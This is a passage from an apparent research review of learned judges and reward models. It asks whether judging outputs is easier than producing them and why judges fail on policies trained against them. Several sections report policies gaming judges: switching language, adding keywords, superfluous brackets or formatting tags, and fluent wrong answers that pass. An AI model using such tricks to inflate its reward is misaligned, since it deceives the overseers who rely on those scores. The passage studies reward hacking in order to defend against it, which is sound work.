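If a question has a single right answer, judging a response takes hardly more work than solving the question. A judge that can solve it can ignore the reasoning it is given, work out the answer and compare. This method doesn't work for tasks with many good answers, such as writing an essay or a research plan. A judge that can write a good plan of its own still has to work out whether a very different plan is good.

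### Whether alignment research is like mathematics

Leike wants to use AI systems for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, so Premise 2 matters most to him in this field. He argues that if research ideas were no easier to evaluate than to come up with, people could not pass on good ones. Everyone would have to come up with each idea themselves, which he finds implausible.

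Because ideas spread, people must be able to evaluate them to some extent, but Leike needs a stronger conclusion than that. Wrong ideas also spread, sometimes for decades, and a field can be good at passing ideas on without being good at separating the right ones from the wrong ones. Leike himself doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are right, though economists have no trouble communicating.

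Much depends on whether alignment research is more like mathematics or informal argument. In mathematics, people usually concede a mistake once someone points to the faulty line. Leike's hope assumes that alignment research is similar. With help at level 2, people could accept research with no flaw that they could confirm if an assistant pointed it out. He adds that an idea people can check might apply far beyond the tasks they can check, much as a short theorem can cover a class of problems that nobody can solve one by one.

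Jurors still reach wrong verdicts even though trained lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases. Wentworth takes this as a sign that an ordinary person often can't tell whether an alleged flaw in an argument is real. If alignment research has the same problem, an assistant that points out flaws will make the argument longer but won't necessarily lead to a better judgment. Parts of the research do seem to have this problem, since a claim about how a future system would behave may depend on a forecast that no one can test yet. Other parts consist of experiments that anyone can rerun.

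### Judging olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check than a Hamiltonian cycle but easier than a research plan. Any mistakes in them are definite, but no simple program can find them. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiads and had three leading models of that year (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write solutions step by step. Removing unusable responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking every step. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked proper justification. By this standard, 58 percent of the steps were right.

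The researchers then had each model judge its own solutions. For every problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged correctly. On all but a few problems, the models did better at judging. The researchers conclude that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

Comparing a judging score with a solving score favors the judge more than it seems to. A judge that accepted every step without reading it would be correct on exactly the steps that were right, so its score would equal the score for solving. It would score higher if it rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

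Separate accuracies for right and wrong steps are more informative. Pandit and colleagues report two kinds of average of these accuracies for each judge, from which the separate figures can be calculated. Across all the solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 98 percent of the right steps but caught only 44 percent of the wrong ones. An older model, GPT-4.1, caught only about 14 percent of the wrong steps. GPT-5 did much better, with the two accuracies averaging 87 percent.

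If half the steps in a set of solutions were right, a judge with Claude Sonnet 4's rates would judge 71 percent of the steps correctly. That is 21 points above the solver's 50 percent, but the judge would still miss more than half of the mistakes. It would also be a poor filter. If one answer in five were right and the judge applied the same rates to whole answers, only 30 percent of the answers it accepted would be right. With a false-positive rate of 10 percent, that figure would be 71 percent.

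The weaker judges failed by accepting nearly everything. One of them, the open model Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The judges' ranking also roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some ability to solve such problems before it can judge solutions to them.

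Reasoning at length raised the balanced score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for judging steps from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller version of the model made hardly any difference, perhaps because each quick judgement skipped the same hard steps.

A judge can score much higher on an easier test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78 on an older benchmark where the task is to find the first mistake in a solution. On the same task in *Hard2Verify* it scored 37, below the 50 that the researchers treat as random guessing. The older benchmark consists largely of problems with a single short answer, and weaker models wrote its solutions.

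### When the model being judged gets stronger

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied more systematically what makes judging hard. They had 15 models answer questions and judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The questions included 2,347 in mathematics, and others tested general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model answered each question 64 times, which let the researchers measure each question's difficulty and each model's ability.

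Judges were more likely to accept right answers on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on whether they caught wrong answers. They caught weak models' errors much more often than strong models' errors, presumably because a strong model's wrong answer tends to be wrong in just one place and well argued everywhere else.

A judge's own ability to solve problems also mattered on problems of medium difficulty, where better solvers were steadily better judges. On easy problems it made little difference, and on the hardest ones it helped only above a certain threshold. In some cases, such as when a strong model wrote the answers, replacing a small judge with the much larger GPT-4o brought no additional benefit.

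This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the same judge through a long training run. A gap measured on the current policy will probably overstate the gap on the next one, even if the next one doesn't try to exploit the judge. Developers can replace the judge as the policy improves, as premise 4 requires, but for strong policies a larger judge may not be enough.

### Judging facts

To find out where the factual gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They worded each fact in ten different ways and trained eight open models on the resulting sentences, using two sizes from each of four model families. As training went on, they tested whether the models could supply each fact, confirm it and reject a false version. None of the test questions appeared in the training data.

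The models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. With more training the gap closed in most cases, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, never produced the facts as well as it verified them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. So a model can often judge a fact it has seen only a few times or has partly forgotten.

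A judge can also accept two contradictory answers. The researchers rewrote the sentences to give each fact a new answer and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. No sentence had marked the old answer as wrong. News and reference works seldom do that either, so a judge that relies on memory may accept outdated claims long after it has learned the current ones.

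Nobody outside the companies controls what the largest models train on, so Davidson and colleagues tested these models on facts that people write about more or less often: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score for about 50 percent of NBA games from around 2013. When given a proposed score, it accepted the right one 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time.

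These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing answers half of the yes-or-no questions correctly but almost never produces the right score. An average of 84 percent on the yes-or-no questions is about two thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect result. That still looks like an advantage over producing the score, but a smaller one than the gap between the raw figures.

The advantage is still useful in practice. Suppose two people disagree about a score from that period and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4 checks both versions, it accepts only the right one 70 percent of the time and only the wrong one about 2 percent of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so the users at least know to look elsewhere.

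Google's Gemini 3 models also had the gap, and its size depended on how much people had written about the subject. Recent models could both produce and verify most share prices, so little gap remained there. For lottery numbers, generation did not fully catch up with verification in any year. Asking the models to reason for longer didn't close the gap.

Smaller versions of the same models had wider gaps because their ability to produce facts fell more than their ability to verify them. Their rate of rejecting false statements also fell more than their rate of accepting true ones. Developers often choose a small judge because training requires so many verdicts, but a small judge is likely to be too lenient on facts.

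### Learning to judge without learning to produce

Results on Olympiad proofs and on facts both suggest that judging and generating improve together, with judging ahead. Razin and colleagues showed that one can also improve without the other improving at all. They studied implicit reward models, which take their scores from a language model's own probabilities, so the same model both judges and generates. Some researchers had suspected that this made it a worse judge, because raising the score of a right answer also makes the model more likely to write that answer, and writing it may be harder to learn than judging it.

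Razin and colleagues proved that the model doesn't have to learn to write right answers. Call the set of right answers to a prompt C, the starting model's probability of producing one of them π₀(C), and the trained model's probability π(C). The judge works perfectly if it scores every right answer above every wrong one by some margin δ. They constructed a perfect judge for which

$$\pi(C) \le \pi_0(C) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

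where β is the constant that turns probabilities into scores. If the margin equals β, the factor on the right is about 2.7. A model that started with one chance in a billion of producing a right answer would still have fewer than three chances in a billion, even though it could recognise a right answer every time. What has to change is the relative probability of right and wrong answers, and both can remain tiny.

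They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles with Pythia-1B, a small language model. Each training example described a network and gave two orderings of its points, one of which was a valid cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid cycle 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. When asked to write cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

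This is the clearest support for premise 2 in the computational sense, but it seems to conflict with Pandit and colleagues' suggestion that judges need some ability to solve the problem themselves. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A model can check a cycle by applying the same simple test to each pair of neighbouring points. There is no comparable routine for checking whether a step in an olympiad proof follows from the previous one, and doing so takes much the same knowledge as writing the step.

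### Judging research proposals

The evidence looks very different for research plans, which have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that no one has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

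The first round of scores was close to useless as a standard, since other researchers agreed with a given preference 53 percent of the time and chance would give 50. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only preferences that the scorer felt strongly confident about. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a difference of at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, for which they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77 percent of the time.

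The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60 percent of the pairs, and the lowest-scoring model agreed on about 41 percent. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and barely. Its score fell to 48 percent at its lowest effort setting.

Some of the errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy on the 74 pairs written for different questions. Developers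 may be able to correct biases like these fairly soon.

However, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. It is hard to rank the models with so few pairs, but there is no evidence here that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at everything else.

The comparison with people has several limitations. The label on each pair is a confident expert's opinion, and nobody carried out the research to check it. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had made a serious effort. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Only the people could discuss their disagreements. Opus 4.6 had also picked the better proposals over several rounds of selection. This may have removed many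 of the faults that a language model can detect, leaving pairs that differ mostly in ways it misses.

The recorded discussions give some direct evidence on the dispute about mathematics and informal argument. Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement and found that in about a third of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or both found the text confusing. Pointing out problems like these can settle the disagreement. In 44 percent of cases, the researchers either had different expectations about what would work or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Pointing out these differences clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. By this count, judging safety proposals is much less like checking a proof than Leike hoped, at least before anyone has run the experiments.

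Models can choose experiments well when they see the results as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate program wrote the code. The model saw the result of each experiment before proposing the next, so it had to make good choices but didn't have to know in advance which ones were good. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, matching experts with less than half as much computing for its experiments, though the margin of error was wide.

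*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar result in safety research. AI agents looked for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of models, and kept the methods that improved scores on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of automation relatively safe because it relies on a benchmark rather than a fallible person to judge what works. That is true to the extent that the benchmark measures the fault. But a benchmark is also a hand-written objective, or close to one, so it brings back the problem that learned judges were supposed to solve.

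### Where premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is best supported for tasks with a short and complete check, such as finding a route or demonstrating a bug. Developers need a learned judge least for these tasks, since a program can often run the check. The premise has moderate support for proofs in ordinary language and facts that a model has seen a few times. Models judge these better than they produce them, but the advantage is modest and shrinks as the policy improves. Weaker judges also get much of their apparent accuracy by accepting almost everything.

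There is so far no good evidence that judging research proposals is easier than generating them, either for models or for people working quickly. Much of what developers most want from a learned judge, such as assessing advice, strategy or long reports, is probably similar to judging proposals. A judge can still be useful for such work, because it may catch obvious errors even when it cannot tell a good plan from a mediocre one.

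In all of this evidence, nobody had chosen the outputs to fool the judge. *Hard2Verify* used models' attempts to solve the problems, and the researchers who altered the basketball scores did not search for the alterations most likely to pass. *TASTE* comes closest to an exception, because a language model had selected the proposals, and the judges did worst there. Training a policy against a judge involves far more selection than that.

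## Why a judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs fails on optimised ones

Premise 3 is that a judge accurate on ordinary outputs stays accurate on the outputs of a policy trained against it. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so it accepts 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones. It is correct on 85 of the 100 answers, which many developers would consider accurate enough to use in training.

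Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, and the judge accepts 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct on 85 answers. Training makes accepted answers more frequent, and the policy can get more accepted either by answering more questions correctly or by replacing wrong answers that the judge rejects with wrong answers that it accepts. The second way is often easier, because the policy already produces ten such answers and training can reinforce them from the first step. If this continues until the judge accepts 45 of the 50 wrong answers, 90 answers pass but still only 50 are right. The judge has not changed, but it is now correct on only 50 of the 100 answers.

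The pass rate does not reveal this, because a policy that answered every question correctly would also pass 90 percent of the time at the judge's original error rates. A developer who relied on the error rates measured before training would conclude that the policy now made no mistakes.

### Random and systematic errors

The example depends on the judge making mistakes in a pattern that a policy can learn. If the judge instead accepted each wrong answer with 20 percent probability, regardless of its content, rewording a wrong answer would not raise its average reward. A right answer would earn 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the policy could raise its reward only by being right more often.

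Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the average reward for an answer as

$$\text{average reward} = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Group-relative training subtracts the mean score of the group, which cancels the first term. What remains is the true reward multiplied by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.7. The policy still learns to give right answers, only more slowly.

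*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic judging errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add errors to a perfect judge and see what two small models learned. Random errors slowed learning, but the models ended up about as accurate as those trained with the perfect judge. Systematically rejecting right answers had much the same effect. When one judge rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector fail. Both models were still rewarded only when they got the sum right.

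Systematically accepting wrong answers did more harm. One judge accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and after about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly all the models' wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving well below the level they could otherwise have reached. Another judge accepted any answer containing a particular keyword. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a model trained with one such keyword got 0.6 percent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate judge.

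Egashira and colleagues then removed half of the first judge's errors by making it accept near misses only if they were too high or, in another version, only if they were too low. The modified judge made fewer mistakes than the original at the start of training, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because its errors all pushed them in one direction.

Even random errors are harmless only up to a point. The policy learns nothing when the multiplier in the formula is zero, as it is when half of all verdicts are flipped at random, and it learns to give wrong answers when the multiplier is negative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40 percent of the questions reversed, compared with 76 percent without reversals. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed. The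 Qwen result may overstate how much error training can tolerate, because a related Qwen model can complete more than half of the benchmark's questions from their opening words, and its score improved even when its rewards were random.

Learned judges probably make few errors that are random in this sense. A trained network gives the same text nearly the same score every time, so its mistakes depend on what the text contains, which the policy controls.

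### A small average error

An accuracy test on ordinary outputs can miss an error entirely if it affects only outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a case of this kind. They assume that training with a KL penalty reaches its theoretical optimum, which has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(x)\, e^{\lambda\, s(x)}$$

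Training multiplies the starting probability of each output x by exp(λs(x)), where s(x) is the output's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The constant λ is the optimisation pressure, and a weaker KL penalty means a larger λ.

Suppose the starting policy produces one bad output in a thousand. Good outputs have a true reward of 0, which the judge scores correctly, but bad outputs have a true reward of −1, which the judge scores as +1. The judge is right 99.9 percent of the time, and its average error is 0.002. At a pressure of 10, training multiplies the weight of the bad outputs by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and their share of the policy's outputs rises from 0.1 percent to 96 percent. The judge's average score rises from almost 0 to 0.96, while the average true reward falls from almost 0 to −0.96. A developer who inspected 1,000 ordinary outputs before training would have a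 37 percent chance of seeing no bad ones.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general limit on the damage:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\lambda}{2} \times C \times V$$

The loss is how far the trained policy falls short of one trained at the same pressure on the true reward, with the KL penalty counted for both. V is the variance of the judge's error on the checked outputs. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of how often training could make the policy produce an output to how often that output appears among the checked outputs. In the example, V is only 0.004, but C is 957 because training has made the bad outputs 957 times as common.

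The theorem's upper limit on the loss here is 19, while the actual loss is 1.6, so a large limit doesn't prove that a policy will turn out badly. But testing a judge in advance measures only V, and a small V guarantees little if training makes C large. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* similarly splits the error of an ordinary reward model into its error on its training data and a factor for how far the policy has moved from those data.

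The theorem also suggests looking for the judge's errors among the outputs that training would push the policy towards. Developers can ask experts to label these instead of ordinary outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a version called envelope sampling, which draws outputs from a policy already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on the rare ones. Suppose the bad outputs in the example come in 100 kinds, and labelling one kind corrects the judge only on that kind. By their formulas, even after 71,000 labels on ordinary outputs, there would be a 95 percent probability that the trained policy still writes bad outputs more than 70 percent of the time. About 1,500 labels on envelope samples would give the same probability of correcting the judge on all 100 kinds.

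In experiments on drafting clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the judge's score is fairly close to the true reward, which the researchers admit usually cannot be verified. Envelope sampling may also miss serious errors in how the judge scores behaviour that a policy optimised against it never produces.

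### How true quality rises and then falls

These examples compare a policy before and after training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens in between, using models of the GPT-3 generation. They needed far more quality measurements than people could supply, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. This large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a smaller model and recorded the gold score throughout.

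As a measure of how far the policy had moved, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they could calculate the divergence directly as log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

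The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how much true quality the policy gains at first, and β measures how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. Under both methods, true quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the score that training maximises keeps rising. Researchers call this decline in true quality over-optimisation.

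Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and the whole gain has gone when d reaches α/β, twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

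With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 16 already gives a true score of 0.99, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 1.16. The user would have to sample about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain, so with these values, over-optimisation through best-of-n mostly wastes computing.

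Reinforcement learning has no such restraint on divergence. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a policy can pass its peak in true quality simply because training continues. Where the peak falls also depends very strongly on the judge. If α/β is 3, cutting β by a tenth nearly doubles the divergence at which true quality starts to fall. Larger reward models had smaller β, and more training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

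Noise in the judge's scores would not by itself make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues show this for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. Quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. If the variances are equal, for example, each two-point increase in score brings a one-point increase in quality on average. The researchers attribute most of the decline in true quality to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

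The curves don't account for at least two problems. The experiment excluded human error, because it treated the gold score as true by definition. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that could.

Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out the separate reward model and using the policy as its own implicit one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three methods of this kind on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that quality rose and then fell in the same way. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward model's accuracy at ranking two answers had no discernible relationship with the quality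 of the policy's summaries.

### What more comparisons can buy

If a larger set of comparisons makes a better judge, developers might hope to solve the problem by collecting enough of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much that could achieve in a simplified model. Each possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, and it can use M comparisons. Its average gain in true quality is then at most

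$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\big(K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

Either term can be the limit. A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the best responses, however much information it has about them. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can at most pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the comparisons. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which grows very slowly with N.

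If every comparison is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling from about 3.9σ to about 5.4σ, an increase of less than 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people and much smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. They measured the highest true quality that best-of-n reached with each smaller model. For the smallest, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, a plain logarithm 99.0 percent, and a curve proportional to the square root of M 80 percent. The logarithm did slightly better than the predicted curve when the labels were noisy. So the experiments strongly support steep diminishing returns but only weakly support this exact formula. The researchers haven't yet tested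 it with people's preferences or by training a policy.

The model also assumes independence, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, whereas a real reward model generalises from the answers it has seen to similar ones. This could take it above the ceiling, but it can also generalise wrongly, which is how true quality comes to fall, and the formula has no term for a fall. The formula also assumes that the pairs were chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover collecting new comparisons as the policy's behaviour changes, which worked for Christiano and colleagues' Atari games.

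Gao and colleagues roughly estimate how much that remedy helps. If developers divide a training run into k stages and retrain the reward model between them, the true score rises by βd log k. At the distance d where a single-stage run peaks, ten stages would more than triple the gain in true score. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the estimate to fail beyond some number of stages.

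### An experiment on school mathematics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tested premise 3 with LLM judges on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems with known answers. The policies were two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Eight different models served as judges, all but one at least as large as the policy they scored. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward was the probability the judge gave to "Yes" rather than "No", after an adjustment.

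Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge, most of them four times, with group-relative training and no KL penalty. At regular intervals, each policy answered 200 problems it had not trained on. The table gives results for seven of the combinations.

| Judge | Policy | Right answers, start → step 150 | Accepted answers, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
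| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in every combination where Wang recorded it, but the policy's accuracy did not detectably rise in any of them. The largest average gain in accuracy at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce with 200 problems. With the weaker judges, accuracy fell, in one case until the policy got almost nothing right and the judge accepted almost everything.

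One accepted solution came from the 1.5B policy after 57 steps with the strongest judge. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The explanation was fluent and contained no trick, and only this line was wrong. The judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82, although a model of its size can add three small numbers.

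To see whether these policies could have learned more from any reward, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward and tested the results on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the judges had limited its learning. The 0.5B policy improved by 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may have more to do with the short training run. The drop from 33 percent to 2 can still be attributed to the judges, since nothing like it happened with true answers.

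The accuracy recorded during training was misleading, even when measured against the correct answers. With the strongest judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy during training rose from 23 to 47 percent. The policy picked its words partly at random during training, but always chose the most probable word in the tests. Wang compared the two methods at step 50 in four combinations and found that training had mostly made the policy's random answers more like its most probable ones, so it had become more consistent but could not solve more problems.

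### The judge's quality or the gap

Wang mainly asked whether the damage depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy it scores, or on the judge's own quality, whatever the policy. This matters for premise 4 because, if only the gap counted, developers could safely use a mediocre judge on weak enough policies.

Wang measured the judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The gap compared the AUC with the policy's starting accuracy. Wang measured the damage by taking the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the starting false-positive rate and calculating what share of them it accepted late in training.

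Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance. In the first, the 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge had the larger gap, and the 1.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge had the better judge. If the gap protected the judge, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge to reach the point of accepting half of those wrong answers. It took about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. By the end, the 3B judge accepted 82 percent of them and the 7B judge 41 percent. The second comparison went the same way.

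Across all 12 combinations, the final damage had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. Only the first was clearly different from zero. Wang's calculations could not establish that the first correlation was really stronger than the second, even though the results look like good evidence for the judge's own quality. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's quality minus one of two constants, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together. The 12 combinations also share policies and judges, so they contain less information than 12 independent ones would. Neither measure had a correlation clearly different from zero with how quickly a judge failed.

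Other evidence is just as incomplete. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence with the same reward model, which suggests that the policy's strength matters little, but they too tried only two sizes. Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss more of a strong model's mistakes suggests that strength does matter. So does an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, cited by Wang, in which hacking was worst when the judge was weaker than the policy. Wang hardly tested that situation, because the one judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, and it also came from another model family. Developers will care most about the case where the policy is stronger than any available judge, and these 12 combinations can't establish what happens then.

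A test on ordinary outputs can reveal little about how badly a judge will fail on optimised ones. Three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored the same 0.5B policy, and their AUCs before training were 0.89 for Qwen, 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for OLMo. By the end of training, they accepted 37, 67 and 85 percent respectively of the wrong answers that they would have rejected at the start. The AUCs ranked the judges correctly but differed by at most 0.06, while the highest of these error rates was more than twice the lowest. Even the Qwen judge, the best of the three, went from accepting 16 percent of the policy's wrong answers to 47 percent.

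### Limiting the optimiser

If a judge is reliable only near the starting policy, developers can try to keep the trained policy close to it. This is the purpose of a KL penalty, which keeps the coverage factor in Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem small.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it is the same for good and bad changes. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers contains a phrase that fools the judge. Putting the phrase in every answer requires a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. A policy needs a divergence of 7.6 to make full use of a thousand comparisons, according to Aouad and colleagues' formula. A limit that allows this would also let the policy use the phrase every time. Developers can set a tighter limit, but they would lose some of the genuine improvement.

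Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. For a policy that had moved a given distance, the penalty raised the judge's score but left the gold score unchanged, so it widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They suspected that this result was sensitive to the settings they used.

Developers have become less willing to use the divergence penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that it slows training, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it for tasks with rule-based checks. Moonshot kept it for stability. Dropping it is riskier with a learned judge, because a large divergence is more likely to mean outputs that the judge scores incorrectly.

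Early stopping needs no change to the training method, but the developer has to know when to stop. The judge's score can't show this, because it keeps rising after quality peaks. The developer needs another measure of quality, such as regular expert reviews of a sample, and if that measure is cheap and reliable, it could have served as the reward. The best stopping point may also come very early. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, policies that were free to move far from their starting point did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. With some of Wang's weaker judges, accuracy never rose above its starting level, so no stopping point would have helped.

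Gradient regularisation, proposed by Ackermann and colleagues, lets the policy move far but steers it away from sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy would lose most of the score. They argue that hacks often sit on such peaks. An odd string of brackets may fool a judge only in exactly that form, while a good explanation stays good if a few words change. So they subtract a penalty that grows with the steepness of the reward around the current policy, measured by the squared length of its gradient. This favours broad, flat regions of high reward. The extra calculation raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with over 7 seconds to generate the answers for it.

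A test of the method on GSM8K used a small LLM judge that could see the correct answer. Although this should make judging easy, policies trained without any penalty still learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives the share of test problems that each policy solved after training.

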